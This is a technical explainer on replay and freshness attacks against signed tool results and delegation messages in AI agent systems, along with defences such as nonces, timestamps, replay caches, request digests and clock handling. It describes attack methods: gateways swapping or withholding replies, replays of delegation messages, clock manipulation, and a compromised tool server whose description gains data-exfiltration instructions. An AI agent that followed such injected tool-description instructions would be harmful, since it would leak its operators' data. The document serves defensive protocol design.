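# Replay and freshness attacks on signed tool responses and agent messages

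## What does a valid signature leave unproved about time?

In a replay attack, an attacker resends a genuine message, or presents it in a context its sender never intended, so that the receiver acts on it. The attacker does not need to forge anything or break a cipher. In the textbook case, someone records a valid instruction to transfer money and sends it to the bank again. If the bank checks only who issued the instruction and whether it was altered, it moves the money again. A related fault can occur without an attacker, when a message arrives late or stays in storage until its content is no longer true. AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out) are vulnerable to both problems because they rely on replies from outside services and may work on one task for hours or days.

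Suppose an agent is updating the software behind a company's website. Before it installs version 4.2 of a package, it asks a vulnerability service whether that version has known flaws. The service signs its answers. The reply reads "none found", the signature checks out, and the agent installs the package. But the service produced that reply last month, and two weeks ago a researcher published a serious flaw in version 4.2. Something between the service and the agent delivered the old reply in place of a new one. The website now runs on vulnerable software, even though the signature check correctly showed that the reply was unchanged since the service signed it.

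### What the signature does prove

The sender runs a signing algorithm on the message and a private key that nobody else holds, then sends the resulting short string, the tag, with the message. The receiver runs a verification algorithm on the message, the tag and the sender's public key, and it returns "valid" or "invalid". In practice the sender signs a hash of the message, which is a fixed-length fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the message changes about half the bits of the fingerprint, so an altered message fails verification with the original tag. A message authentication code (MAC) works similarly but uses one secret key that both sides share. The sender computes a tag from the message and the key, and the receiver computes a tag from the message that arrived and checks that the two match.

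According to the textbook chapter *Cryptographic Building Blocks*, a digital signature gives assurance of who originated a message and that its content is unaltered, and it makes it hard for the signer to deny having signed. A message authentication code (MAC) lacks this last property because either holder of the shared key could have made the tag. The difference hardly matters for questions of time, and *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), the internet standard for signing web requests and responses, uses "signature" for both.

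Signature verification uses only a message, a signature and a key, so the result doesn't depend on the current time or on earlier messages. A message that was valid last month will still be valid today and next year, as long as the receiver still trusts the key. *Handbook of Applied Cryptography* (Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone, 1997) includes this limit in its definition of data origin authentication, which identifies the source of data created "at some (typically unspecified) time in the past". It uses a separate term, transaction authentication, for the stronger service that also shows a message to be unique and timely. For that service, the sender has to add something that varies with time, such as a random challenge, a sequence number or a timestamp.

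A certificate's expiry date doesn't show whether a message is recent. A certificate is a third party's signed statement that a public key belongs to a named owner. Its expiry date, like its issuer's ability to revoke it early, applies to the key, so a month-old message still passes if the key is good for another year. A timestamp inside the signed message is better evidence of the message's age, but Backman and colleagues define a signature's creation time as a value "asserted by the signer", and it doesn't help a receiver that never compares it with a clock.

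### Four open questions

A receiver with a validly signed message still has four things to check, and the message can fail any one of these checks while passing the other three.

| Question | A signed message that fails on this point alone |
|---|---|
| Has the receiver accepted this message before? | An approval for a €500 payment, signed ten seconds ago, arrives twice, and the bank pays twice. |
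| Is it recent? | A reply that the agent asked for three weeks ago arrives now, for the first time. Its content happens still to hold, but the agent has no grounds for thinking so. |
| Does it answer this request? | An agent asks about versions 4.1 and 4.2 in the same second, and somebody swaps the two replies, neither of which names its version. |
| Is its content still true? | The service signs "none found" at 10:00, a researcher publishes a flaw at 10:01, and the agent installs the package at 10:05. |

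A message is stale if it is too old for the receiver's purpose, even if nobody has seen it before. It is fresh if the receiver can show that it is recent or that it belongs to the present exchange. It is current if its content is still true when the receiver uses it. The last row of the table describes a message that is fresh by either test but no longer current.

Some of the clearest examples come from attestation, in which a machine sends a signed report on the software it is running. The verifier first sends the machine a nonce, a value used only once, which the machine must include in the report. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for such reports, states two properties for formal proof: that any nonce in accepted evidence came from that verifier, and that the verifier never accepts evidence with the same nonce more than once. A verifier with only the first property could accept the same report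 twice, so the design needs both. Together they keep the verifier from accepting old reports, though an attacker can still send them.

*Trust a Few* (2026) works out the minimum assumptions behind a simple signed exchange, in which one party sends a nonce and the other signs it, so that the first can be sure it has just spoken with the second. In this exchange, only the secrecy of the signing key prevents forgery, and only the uniqueness of the nonce prevents replay. Storing the key in more secure hardware therefore gives no protection against replay when the nonce is missing.

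The same exchange also shows that the reply cannot be older than the time the first party has spent waiting. The nonce did not exist before the first party sent it, so the second party must have signed the reply afterwards. The wait may be a second for a web request, but it is three days for an agent that hands out a task on Monday and reads the reply on Thursday.

*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes a replay flaw in Project Veraison, open-source software for verifying attestation reports. The reports came from a software emulation of a TPM, a security chip, and each had the verifier's nonce under its signature. Veraison's reference code checked the signature and a digest of the machine's measured state, but did not check the nonce. An old report replayed byte for byte in a new session therefore received the verdict "affirming".

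The repair took one code change, which passed the nonce to the verifier's policy, and one policy rule, which compared it with the nonce the session expected. The same bytes were then still rated "affirming" in their own session but "contraindicated" in the new one. The test used one emulated chip, but I don't think a real chip would have changed the result, because the signed data already contained the evidence of replay and the code didn't make the comparison.

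The fourth question differs from the others because no check on the message can settle it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to a protocol that connects agents with tools, gives an example. A security team audits a tool server and approves it. Weeks later, an attacker takes over the server and adds instructions to send data out to the description of its file-reading tool. The team's approval is genuine and was correct when given, but the server has since changed. *MCP-38* recommends that operators sign their tool descriptions and that clients store a hash of the version they approved. The stored hash gives more protection here, because an older description with a valid signature would still pass a signature check. Even without an attacker, a service whose database is a month behind will put new signatures on old information.

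### The agent's working loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop by ordinary software called the harness. The harness gives the model a text, called the context, that contains the instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) dates the introduction of such structured calls to 2023. The harness sends the call to the tool's server, checks the reply, adds this tool result to the context and runs the model again. An agent can also send a delegation message, which gives a task or the authority to act to another agent that has its own loop.

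Any signature check happens in the harness, and the model receives the signing date only if the harness includes it in the text. The harness normally checks a result once, when it arrives, but the result stays in the context and the model may use it many hours later.

Two protocols carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. An agent can look up what a server offers and then call it. According to Goujon's *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and it has been a project of the Agentic AI Foundation since December 2025. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), governed by the Linux Foundation, lets agents give tasks to one another and work on them together.

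Adding a MAC to such messages would not answer any of the four questions, so *Breaking the Protocol* (2026), which proposes a MAC for MCP, also includes a timestamp and a nonce.

### Who can replay or delay a message

None of the following parties needs the signing key.

- Someone on the network between the agent and the service, such as the operator of a hostile wireless access point. Replay takes the ability to copy a message in a form the receiver will accept and to send it again. Delay takes only the ability to hold traffic back.
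- A gateway or cache. It needs a place on the path where it handles messages in readable form, and many company networks provide one by design. It need not be hostile: a cache with too generous a storage rule is enough to produce last month's "none found".
- A malicious peer agent. It needs to have received a genuine message once, in the normal course of work. If a delegation message does not name its intended recipient and task, the peer can present it to a third party, or present it again after the task is over.
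- A reader of logs or stored messages. This person needs read access to a log, a message queue or a backup, and some way of reaching the receiver. Operators who keep complete messages with their tags, as good evidence for a later audit, also keep everything a replay requires, possibly for years.
- An honest client that retries. It needs nothing beyond its normal access. It sends an order, the confirmation gets lost, and after a timeout it sends the order again, so that a server which treats the two as separate orders ships twice.

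### What an encrypted connection adds

Most of these messages travel over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. For each connection, the server supplies a new random value that both sides use in deriving the keys. Traffic recorded on an earlier connection cannot be replayed on a new one because the keys are different. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, attributes the protection of ordinary data against replay to the server's random value.

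Rescorla makes an exception for early data, which a returning client may send immediately, under a key from an earlier connection, to save a round trip. The server has contributed nothing new at that point, and the standard doesn't guarantee protection against replay between connections. Rescorla calls this especially relevant for data authenticated inside the application protocol, a description that fits a signed tool call. *TLS 1.3 0-RTT and Anti-Replay*, a blog post on the standard, says that at minimum each server instance must accept the same early data no more than once. A service spread over twenty machines could therefore accept the same early request twenty times and still comply. According to the same post, any application whose clients retry needs its own defence, since TLS cannot distinguish a deliberate retry from a replay.

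For ordinary data, TLS stops someone on the network from replaying messages but not from delaying them, because it doesn't timestamp the data, and delayed traffic still decrypts correctly if the connection stays open. TLS doesn't stop the other parties from replaying messages. A peer agent and a retrying client sit at the ends of a connection, and a log reader works from a store behind one. Backman and colleagues point out that TLS guarantees integrity and authenticity only over a single connection, while the path from client to application may consist of several, with a gateway or an inspection appliance decrypting everything in between. The company's own gateway could deliver last month's "none found" over a connection it opened a second ago, and TLS would protect that reply on its way to the agent.

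## How can a receiver tell that a message is new?

To reject an old reply, such as last month's "none found", the agent has to compare a value in the reply with something it already knows. This can be a value it has just sent, a list of values it has already accepted, the time on its own clock, or the number of the last message. The sender has to sign the value along with the rest of the reply, because otherwise anyone who can alter the reply in transit could replace an old value with a newer one.

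### A challenge that comes back signed

Suppose the harness asks the vulnerability service about version 4.2.

1. The harness draws a random nonce, stores it beside the question, and sends both to the service.
2. The service signs its answer together with the nonce and returns them.
3. The harness checks the signature and compares the returned nonce with the stored one. If they match, it accepts the reply and deletes the stored nonce.

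Last month's reply contains a different nonce, so it fails the comparison. A second copy of today's reply also fails, because the harness is no longer waiting for a reply with that nonce. As in the signed exchange described earlier, a matching reply must be newer than the challenge. *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) says that the challenge does not generally need encryption.

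The nonce should also be hard to guess. Suppose the harness numbers its questions in order and the service answers anyone who asks. An attacker can ask about version 4.2 today with the number 1500, keep the signed "none found", and deliver it weeks later when the harness reaches question 1500. A random 128-bit nonce prevents this, and the chance of any repeat among a billion such nonces is below one in 10²⁰. *Kerberos Security With Clocks Adrift* (Davis and Geer, 1995) adds that an attacker must not be able to make the receiver reissue an old challenge, because the old answer would then match. An agent could also repeat its challenges without an attacker's help if it restarts from a saved copy of its memory that includes the state of its random number generator.

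A challenge adds little overhead to a tool call because the agent already sends a request, which can carry a 16-byte nonce without an extra message. A delegation message or notification arrives unrequested, so the receiver has had no chance to send a nonce. The receiver could reply with a challenge and wait for a signed response, but that takes three messages instead of one and requires the sender to still be online. *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) addresses this problem for electronic mail, which may arrive after the sender has gone offline.

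Some protocols do include the extra exchange. *Echo, Request-Tag, and Token Processing* (Amsüss et al., 2022) defines an option for CoAP, a web-like protocol for small devices, that lets a server check that a request is fresh by having the client repeat a value the server chose. An agent can often avoid the problem by treating a notification as a prompt to query the service. For example, when it is notified of a new flaw in version 4.2, it sends the service a query with its own nonce and acts on the reply.

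### When the sender speaks first

If the receiver cannot send a challenge, the sender can choose the nonce and sign it with the message. The receiver checks the signature and looks for the nonce in its replay cache, the record of nonces it has already accepted. If the nonce is there, the receiver rejects the message; otherwise it records the nonce and acts on the message. This proves only that the receiver has not accepted the message before, so it will still accept a delegation message that an attacker has held back for three weeks.

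The receiver has to check a message's signature before recording its nonce. Otherwise, an attacker could copy the nonce from a delegation message in transit, send it ahead in a forged message, and cause the receiver to reject the genuine one. The receiver must also look up and record the nonce in a single atomic operation, or it could accept two copies that arrive together because neither lookup finds the nonce. If nothing else in the message limits its age, the receiver has to keep every nonce for as long as it trusts the sender's key.

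A timestamp shows how old a message is. The sender signs the time with the message, and the receiver accepts it only if that time falls within the validity window W around its own clock reading. If W is five minutes, the receiver rejects yesterday's delegation message even if it has never seen it before. The receiver needs no record of earlier messages, but both parties need reasonably accurate clocks, and the receiver has to trust the sender to state the time correctly. The receiver will still accept a second copy that arrives within the window.

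Needham and Schroeder therefore combined timestamps with a record of messages in their design for mail. The recipient keeps a register of the sender and timestamp of each item, and rejects any item that is already on the register or older than an interval T. It can safely discard entries older than T, because the age check would reject any further copy. Kerberos, a login system that MIT developed in the 1980s, uses the same combination, with an allowance of five minutes. Burrows and colleagues noted that implementations did not always check for repeats.

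A timestamp can also serve as a challenge. The textbook chapter *Authentication Protocols* describes a protocol in which Bob sends Alice the time on his clock, and she signs it and sends it back. Bob checks it against his own clock, so the two clocks need not agree. However, a timestamp is easier to predict than a random nonce. If Alice signs challenges from anyone, an attacker could have her sign a future time and replay her response when Bob sends that time as a challenge.

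The sender puts a sequence number (1, 2 and so on) in each message before signing it, and the receiver remembers the highest number it has accepted from that sender. The receiver rejects any message whose number is not higher. Open University's *Sequence numbers* describes a stricter check, in which each number must be exactly one higher than the last, so a receiver that gets message 8 directly after message 6 also knows that message 7 is missing.

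Storing one number per sender takes far less space than a cache, but the number doesn't show how old a message is. If message 7 is the latest one sent, an attacker can hold it back for a month and it will still be the next in order. When an agent sends messages in parallel, message 8 may arrive before message 7, and a receiver that accepts only higher numbers will then drop 7. Receivers can allow for this by tracking which of the last few dozen numbers they have seen. Both parties also have to keep their count through a restart. If the receiver's count resets to zero, it will accept every old message again.

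### Tying the answer to the question

A recent reply may still answer a different question, as with the earlier swapped replies about versions 4.1 and 4.2. Suppose version 4.1 has no known flaws and version 4.2 has a critical one. The service signs each answer together with the time, but signs nothing about the question.

A hostile gateway swaps the two replies. Both have valid signatures and timestamps only seconds old, and the harness has received neither before, so it accepts them. It records "none found", the answer to the other query, as the result for version 4.2, and the agent installs the vulnerable package.

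In request binding, the service also hashes the bytes of the request it received and signs the resulting digest together with the answer. The harness computes the digest of the request it sent about version 4.2 and compares the two. The swapped reply contains the digest of the request about version 4.1, so the harness rejects it. The gateway cannot change the digest without invalidating the signature.

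The gateway could instead change the question from 4.2 to 4.1 before passing it to the service. The service would correctly answer "none found" and sign the digest of the altered question, which again would not match the one the harness computed. A nonce alone would not catch this, because the gateway could leave the nonce unchanged. If the service signed only a digest of the question, an old reply to the same question would pass, because the digest is the same every month. The simplest fix is to put the nonce inside the request, so that one digest covers both.

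| What the service signs with the answer | Gateway swaps two replies | Gateway alters the question | Gateway returns last month's reply to the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Harness accepts | Harness accepts | Harness accepts |
| The nonce | Harness rejects | Harness accepts | Harness rejects |
| A digest of the question, without a nonce | Harness rejects | Harness rejects | Harness accepts |
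| A digest of the request, nonce included | Harness rejects | Harness rejects | Harness rejects |

The digest has to cover everything that could change the answer, such as the tool's name, its inputs and the account it reads from. Both sides also have to hash identical bytes. If a gateway merely reorders the fields of a request, the digests won't match and the harness will reject a correct answer. Under the HTTP signature standard, the signature on a response can cover parts of the request. An identifier that matches replies to requests is weaker than a digest, and it fails altogether if the client reuses it insecurely. Amsüss and colleagues therefore forbid insecure reuse of CoAP's identifiers, called tokens.

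### Needham-Schroeder and the old session key

Needham and Schroeder's 1978 protocol used both protections, but only for one of the two parties. The protocol lets computer A start a private conversation with computer B. A trusted server shares a long-term secret key with each of them and issues a new session key for the conversation. Encryption under a shared key shows where a message came from, as a signature would.

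1. A sends the server the names of A and B and a nonce.
2. The server replies under A's long-term key with the nonce, B's name, the session key, and a sealed packet for B. The packet contains the session key and A's name, encrypted under B's long-term key.
3. A forwards the packet to B.
4. B sends A a nonce encrypted with the session key.
5. A returns that nonce minus one, encrypted with the same key.

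In message 2, the nonce shows that the reply is new, and B's name ties it to A's request. Needham and Schroeder explain that without the nonce, an attacker could substitute an old reply and make A reuse an old session key. If the reply left out B's name, an attacker could change the name in message 1 and A would unknowingly talk to somebody else.

B has no such protection, because the packet contains neither a nonce from B nor a date. Needham and Schroeder saw that B was in a weaker position and added messages 4 and 5, which prove that the other party knows the session key now, but not that the key is new.

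Denning and Sacco published the resulting attack in 1981, in *Timestamps in key distribution protocols*. An attacker records the packet and later obtains the session key inside it. Even months later, the attacker can send B the same packet, decrypt B's challenge with that key, and return the right answer, so B mistakes the attacker for A. Needham and Schroeder's follow-up note, *Authentication Revisited* (1987), acknowledged the criticism that an enemy could keep up this pretence indefinitely. A worker agent is in B's position when a planning agent forwards it a permission issued by a third party.

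Denning and Sacco's remedy adds a timestamp to the server's reply and to the packet. B can then reject an old packet without a challenge, so their version needs only the first three messages. An attacker can still send the packet to B twice while the timestamp is acceptable, which makes B believe that A wants two sessions. The Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key* credits this attack to Gavin Lowe (1997).

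Other repairs avoided clocks. *A key distribution protocol using event markers*, which Bauer, Berson and Feiertag published in 1983, describes a protocol that does not rely on absolute time. In Needham and Schroeder's own 1987 repair, the exchange begins with B, so that B's nonce can reach the server and come back inside the packet.

### From "once said" to "believes"

Burrows and colleagues turned such arguments into a formal system, now known as BAN logic after its three authors. In it, "P believes X" means that P may act as though X were true. Its main argument applies three rules in order:

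- **Message meaning.** If P believes that a key belongs to Q, and sees X signed with that key, then P believes that Q once said X.
- **Nonce verification.** If P also believes that X is fresh, then P believes that Q believes X.
- **Jurisdiction.** If P also believes that Q is an authority on X, then P believes X.

The logic counts a statement as fresh if nobody sent it in any message before the current run of the protocol. If one part of a message is fresh, the whole message is, so a single nonce covered by the signature is enough to make an entire tool result fresh. From a signed "none found" without a nonce, the agent can conclude only that the service once said this. The nonce verification rule, which requires a fresh message, is the only rule that lets the agent move from "the service once said this" to "the service believes this".

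Burrows, Abadi and Needham analysed the 1978 Needham-Schroeder protocol and could complete the proof for B only by assuming that B already believed the session key to be fresh. They report that Needham and Schroeder had not realised they were assuming this.

The analysis also found a flaw in the Andrew secure RPC protocol, which a client used when connecting to a new server. The two exchanged challenges correctly, but the server then sent a new session key in a final message that contained nothing the client could use to check that it was fresh. An attacker could replace this message with the final message from an older run. Adding the client's nonce to the server's final message fixed the protocol. A harness has the same weakness if it challenges a tool server at the start of a session but then accepts signed results without nonces.

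A draft of the X.509 standard had a different flaw, which an attacker could exploit without stealing a key. The draft suggested that B need not check the timestamp on A's first message, because A would later sign a nonce from B. The attacker, C, replays an old first message from A and receives B's nonce. C then gets A to start a separate exchange with C and sends A B's nonce as its own. A signs it, C forwards the signature, and B concludes that the old message is recent. The fix was to have A sign B's name along with the nonce. Lowe found a similar relay attack on Needham and Schroeder's separate public-key protocol in 1995, and the fix listed in the Security Protocols Open Repository also adds a name, that of the responder. An agent that signs any bare nonce it receives can be attacked the same way.

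BAN logic assumes that whatever a party believes during a run stays true until the run ends. This assumption is reasonable for a one-second handshake, but not for an agent's three-day task.

### Syverson's classes of replay

Checking for a fresh nonce did not prevent a replay attack on Burrows and colleagues' revision of a protocol by Yahalom. In their version, B accepts a session key from an encrypted packet that contains A's name, the key and B's current nonce. *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* (Syverson, 1994) showed how an attacker could make B produce such a packet. The attacker opens a second run alongside the first and, posing as A, sends B a "nonce" made by joining A's and B's nonces from the first run. B encrypts it after A's name, as the protocol requires. The attacker sends this packet back to B in the first run, and B accepts A's nonce, which anyone could have read, as the secret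 key. The attack works only if B's software accepts two joined nonces as one, and a nonce as a key. Labelling each field inside the protected data would prevent both errors.

Syverson classifies replays by where the message came from and where it goes. It may come from an earlier run, another run in progress, or the same run, and it may go back to its sender, to a third party, or to its intended recipient. The agent examples below illustrate the nine combinations. In them, a run is one tool call with its reply, or one task that agents carry out together. In the column for messages that return to their sender, both agents share a MAC key, because a signature made with A's private key would not verify as B's.

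| Origin of the message | Back to its sender (reflection) | To a third party (deflection) | To the intended recipient (straight replay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier run (classic replay) | Agent A told agent B "task complete" last week. An attacker returns the message to A, which takes it for B's report on today's task. | A told B to deploy a build last week. B passes the order to agent C, which deploys it today. | The agent receives last month's "none found" again. |
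| Another run in progress (interleaving) | A sends B a challenge. An attacker posing as B sends A the same challenge in a second run, and uses A's answer as B's. | C challenges a malicious agent that claims to be A. The malicious agent has A sign the challenge in another run, and forwards the result. | A gateway swaps the replies to two parallel tool calls. |
| Same run (run-internal attack) | A proposes a price and expects the same terms back as acceptance. An attacker returns A's own proposal. | A sends "approved" to the testing agent. An attacker also delivers it to the deployment agent. | B needs one approval before testing and another before deployment. An attacker delivers the first approval twice. |

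Each protection stops only some of the attacks in this table. According to Syverson, a mechanism that shows only that a message is recent stops just classic replays. Tying each message to one run also stops interleavings, but not attacks within the same run. Including the sender's name stops reflections. Stopping deflections to a third party also requires the recipient's name. Neither name helps when the attacker delivers A's first approval to B a second time, so A has to include the step it is approving in the signed data.

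Industrial protocols often combine several protections. OPC UA, a standard for communication between industrial machines, includes session identifiers, timestamps, sequence numbers and request identifiers in every request and response, according to the OPC Foundation's *Message replay*. The table below compares the mechanisms, assuming the receiver checks them correctly.

| Mechanism | State the receiver keeps | Need for clocks | Property proved |
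|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge nonce | Each nonce still awaiting a reply | None | The sender signed after the receiver issued the challenge. The receiver accepts one reply per challenge if it then deletes the nonce. |
| Challenge nonce with request digest | The nonce and digest of each open request | None | The same, and the reply belongs to this exact request. |
| Sender-chosen nonce with replay cache | Every accepted nonce, for as long as the receiver trusts the key | None | The receiver has not accepted this message before. |
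| Timestamp | No record of messages | Both parties, accurate to well within W | The sender signed recently, if its clock was right. |
| Timestamp with replay cache | Identifiers of accepted messages whose timestamps are still within the window | Both parties, accurate to well within W | The message is recent and the receiver has not accepted it before. |
| Sequence number | The highest accepted number for each sender | None | The message comes after every message already accepted from that sender. |

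## How long should a message stay valid, and what happens when clocks disagree?

A receiver that combines timestamps with a replay cache has to settle how old a message it will accept and how long it will remember each nonce. Suppose a message has the timestamp t and the receiver's clock reads now. After checking the signature, the receiver accepts the message only if

|now − t| ≤ W, and the nonce is not in the replay cache.

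The rule uses the absolute difference because the sender's clock may be ahead of the receiver's, which can give a legitimate message a timestamp later than the receiver's current time. If W is 300 seconds and the receiver's clock reads 10:00:00, the receiver accepts timestamps from 9:55:00 to 10:05:00.

### How long to keep a nonce

A message passes the time check until the receiver's clock reads t + W, so the receiver has to keep the message's nonce until then. If the sender's clock is ahead of the receiver's by W, the receiver could accept the message as early as t − W. The receiver may therefore have to keep the nonce for 2W, or ten minutes when W is five minutes.

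It is an easy mistake to delete each nonce W seconds after receipt. Suppose W is 300 seconds and the sender's clock is 200 seconds ahead:

- At second 0 the message arrives with the timestamp 200. The receiver accepts it and records the nonce.
- At second 300 the cache deletes the nonce.
- From second 300 to second 500, a copy of the message passes both checks, because its timestamp is at most 300 seconds old and the cache no longer holds its nonce.
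- After second 500 the time check rejects any further copy.

The programmer can close this gap by storing t + W with each nonce and deleting the nonce only after that time. Keeping every nonce for 2W after receipt also works but takes more space.

At 50 messages a second, a cache that keeps nonces for 600 seconds needs room for 30,000 entries. If the senders' clocks are accurate and the receiver deletes each nonce at t + W, the cache will normally hold about half as many. With a 32-byte hash for each message, 30,000 entries take up just under a megabyte, so memory is rarely a good reason to shorten the window.

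The window can also be narrower on one side. Mitchell (2005), in *Timestamps and authentication protocols*, separates the largest expected clock difference, T, from the longest expected transit time, D. The receiver accepts a timestamp between now − T − D and now + T. Transit can only make a message look older, so only the past side has to allow for D. If T is 10 seconds and D is 290, the receiver still accepts messages that look 300 seconds old, but it accepts timestamps no more than 10 seconds ahead. It has to keep each nonce for at most 2T + D, or 310 seconds, so at 50 messages a second it needs room for 15,500 entries.

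### When the cache fails

A cache with room for 10,000 nonces fills up in 200 seconds at 50 messages a second. If the receiver makes room by deleting the oldest nonce, an attacker can replay a message during the last 100 seconds of its five-minute window. An attacker with a valid account can make the receiver delete nonces sooner by sending many genuine messages.

When its nonce cache is full, the receiver can simply refuse new messages until old entries expire, with a limit for each sender so that one busy client cannot shut out the rest. Alternatively, it can delete entries early, keep the latest timestamp among them as a cutoff, and reject any new message stamped at or before it. This blocks every duplicate, but some honest messages will arrive too late and the sender will have to sign them again.

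Liskov, Shrira and Wroclawski (1990), in *Efficient At-most-once Messages Based on Synchronized Clocks*, described a protocol that guarantees to detect duplicates even when the receiver has stored nothing about the sender. Liskov also argued that algorithms should preferably depend on synchronized clocks for performance, not correctness, because synchronization occasionally fails. The cutoff fits that advice, since a bad clock leads to extra rejections instead of a second payment.

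A restart is more dangerous than a full cache, because a receiver that restarts with an empty cache will accept every recent message a second time. *Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005), the standard for the Kerberos login system, requires a server that has lost its record to reject all requests until the clock skew interval has passed. The safe wait is 2W from the crash. If W is five minutes and the server waits only that long, a message it accepted just before the crash, from a client whose clock was five minutes fast, will still pass the time check for another five minutes.

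A receiver can avoid the wait by writing each nonce to disk before it acts on the message. It can also send challenges to its clients until the wait would have ended. Many cloud services start a new copy of a program for each burst of work and discard it afterwards. A tool server that runs this way has to keep its nonces in an outside database, because each new copy starts with empty memory. Restoring that database from last night's backup loses today's nonces, so the operator should treat a restore like any other lost cache.

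As with TLS early data, replicas with separate caches can each accept the same message once. Neuman requires servers that share an identity to share a replay cache, even if they offer different services, unless the application protocol removes the need for one. If one server doesn't record the requests it receives, an attacker can replay them to another.

For agents, the usual remedy would be a shared database that looks up and inserts the nonce in one atomic step. A database that copies new entries to other regions a few seconds later isn't sufficient, because an attacker can replay the message in another region before the nonce arrives there. Replicas have to refuse messages when they can't reach the database. Otherwise, an attacker could disable the protection by disrupting the database. A load balancer could instead send all messages from one sender to the same replica, but it would have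 to move that sender's nonces whenever it changed the assignment. The sender could also name one replica in the signed message so that the others reject it.

### How much clock error to allow

A Kerberos client proves its identity with a ticket and an authenticator. A central server issues the ticket, which may be valid for hours. For each request, the client adds an authenticator, a short encrypted record that contains the time on the client's clock. The receiving server rejects the authenticator if that time differs too much from its own. Neuman gives a typical tolerance of about five minutes, which administrators can change for each server. *Clock Skew*, part of the documentation for MIT's version of Kerberos, gives a default of 300 seconds and explains that the limit stops intruders from setting back their clocks to keep using expired tickets.

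Five minutes is generous for ordinary drift. Mitchell assumes clocks accurate to a few seconds a day, and a clock that drifts three seconds a day would take 100 days to be off by five minutes. Larger errors are more likely to come from a wrong setting, a virtual machine that resumes with an old time, or an attack.

Clock skew changes how long a message is actually valid. If the validity window W is 300 seconds and the sender's clock is 200 seconds ahead, the receiver will accept the message for 500 seconds after the sender signed it. If the sender's clock is 200 seconds behind, the message has only 100 seconds to arrive. Making W large relative to the skew avoids rejecting legitimate messages, but gives an attacker more time to replay them.

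Kerberos clients can also correct for skew without changing the system clock. Davis and Geer described this change as minor and consistent with the existing protocol. In Neuman's version, the central server's reply at login contains the server's current time and the client's nonce. The client stores the difference between that time and its own clock, then applies it to later timestamps. Neuman forbids setting the machine's clock from this reply because only that user's key authenticates it, so a dishonest user could work with an attacker to produce a false reply containing any time.

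The time a receiver uses for these checks should never move backwards. If it goes back an hour, messages from an hour ago become acceptable again, and the receiver can't recognize them as replays because its cache has already deleted their nonces. Mitchell proposes that each device keep an offset to add to its clock and increase it whenever the clock moves back, so that the total never decreases. Devices only need to agree with each other on the time, so in his scheme a device also moves its total forward when it receives an authenticated message with a later timestamp.

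This has its own weakness, because one device with a very fast clock could push every other device's clock far into the future. Mitchell suggests limiting the size of each jump or asking a trusted third party for the time before making one. The limit alone isn't enough, since a malicious device could send many small increases.

### Gong's attack

*A security risk of depending on synchronised clocks* (Li Gong, 1992) describes an attack that starts when a sender's clock runs fast and gives a message a future timestamp. The attacker withholds the message, then delivers it when the receiver's clock has caught up.

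Suppose a planning agent's clock is an hour fast. At 10:00 it signs the instruction "deploy build 7" with the timestamp 11:00, and a hostile gateway withholds the message. At 10:05 an administrator corrects the clock. At 10:10 the planner learns of a flaw in build 7 and orders build 8, which the worker agent installs. At 11:00 the gateway delivers the first message. The signature is valid, the timestamp matches the worker's clock, and the nonce is new to the worker, so the worker replaces build 8 with build 7.

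A replay cache cannot help, because the worker receives the message only once. A rule against future timestamps doesn't help either, because the gateway waits until the timestamp has passed. Correcting the planner's clock does not protect against misuse of messages the planner has already signed.

A challenge from the worker would stop the attack, and so would a rising sequence number, since the order for build 8 would have the higher number. After finding a fast clock, the operator can replace the planner's signing key and have every receiver reject the old one. Timestamps alone can't identify the messages signed while the clock was wrong, because the planner's honest messages between 10:05 and 11:05 will carry the same range of times.

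Mitchell calls this attack very difficult to deal with, though he thinks it unlikely to matter when the protocol only sets up a key at the start of a session. An attacker gains little by delaying such an exchange. Delay is more harmful for an agent, because an instruction to deploy software takes effect as soon as it arrives.

### Attacks on the source of time

An attacker may be able to change a clock instead of waiting for it to fail. Moving the sender's clock forward creates the conditions for Gong's attack, while moving the receiver's clock back by a month makes a month-old "none found" response look recent. NCC Group's *Time as an attack surface* warns that many systems treat time as trusted infrastructure and that a subtle change can be enough to bypass authentication.

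Most computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). *NTP Extention with Khronos* (Rozen-Schiff, 2024) describes how an attacker can shift a client's time by interfering with its traffic to the time servers or by taking over the servers. Other clocks follow a broadcast signal. According to Dark Reading's *What Happens If Time Gets Hacked* (2021), the security researcher Adam Laurie used an open-source tool to simulate such a signal and change the time on a clock in a live demonstration.

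Network Time Security (NTS) adds authentication to NTP. The client sets up keys with a server over TLS, then uses them to check that the time replies are genuine. An attacker on the network can no longer forge a reply but can still delay one. NTP estimates the difference between two clocks by assuming that the request and the reply took equally long. If an attacker delays only the reply by 0.8 seconds, the client's estimate shifts by 0.4 seconds.

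Encryption can't prevent this, but the error is at most half the round-trip delay, according to the IETF's *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol*. With NTP's standard maximum distance of one second, the attacker can shift the clock by at most half a second, which hardly matters to a receiver whose W is 300 seconds.

A computer that has just started may not have the correct time, and without it the computer cannot check whether the time server's certificate has expired. The IETF suggests that clients regularly save the time to disk and refuse any certificate that expired before the last saved time. It also advises clients not to fall back to plain NTP unless the user explicitly allows it, because an attacker could otherwise block the secure setup and then forge plain NTP replies.

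NTS shows which server sent the time, but that server could still be wrong. Roughtime, an experimental protocol, lets a client detect such errors and prove them to others. According to Ladd and Dansarie (2026), in *Roughtime*, the client queries at least three servers run by different parties:

1. The client sends a random nonce to the first server. The server returns the time and a margin of error, under a signature that also covers a value derived from the client's request.
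2. The client hashes the whole response together with a new random value, and uses the result as its nonce for the second server. The second request therefore cannot be older than the first response.
3. The client continues in this way through the list, then goes through the same list again in the same order.
4. For each pair of responses, the client checks that the earliest time allowed by the earlier response is no later than the latest time allowed by the later one.

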